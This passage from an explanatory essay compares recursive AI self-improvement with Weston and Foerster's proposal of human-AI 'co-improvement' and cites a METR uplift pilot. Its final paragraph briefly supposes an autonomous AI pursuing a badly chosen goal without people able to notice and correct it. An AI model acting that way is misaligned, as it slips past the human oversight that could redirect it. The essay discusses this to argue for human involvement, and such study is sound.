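### Improving AI together

The same argument applies to AI research. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) describes growing interest at start-ups and leading AI companies in recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs better versions of itself. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), who worked at Meta, instead propose "co-improvement", which means building AI specifically to do research with people so that both become more capable. They argue that this would be faster and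 safer than removing people from the process.

They argue for speed because people and AI currently have different strengths, and AI gets better at whatever developers train it to do. Much effort has gone into coding, but research also involves choosing problems, designing experiments and working out why something failed. They want benchmarks and training data for collaboration on each of these. Epoch's tests support the claim that AI still needs help with research judgement.

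As AI improves, people also need less time to get the same result. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people used one of two AI models to make a program for training AI run faster. Those with the newer model, Claude Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours of human work to match what people with Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot compared two assistants, so it doesn't show how much of the result came from the person. If AI eventually does better research alone, speed will no longer be a reason to keep people involved, and a company that does so could fall behind one that doesn't.

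Involving people could make AI research safer even if they are not better researchers than the AI. An autonomous system might pursue a badly chosen goal, and people who take part at every step have more chances to notice and change direction. Weston and Foerster expect that co-improvement would also lead to a system that can improve itself, but one that people had helped to shape. They offer no experiment to show that this would work. Researchers would need to understand the AI's work well enough to object to it, and at the software company, people read a shrinking share of the code as AI wrote more of it. If researchers approved results they could not follow, they would slow the work down without making it much safer.
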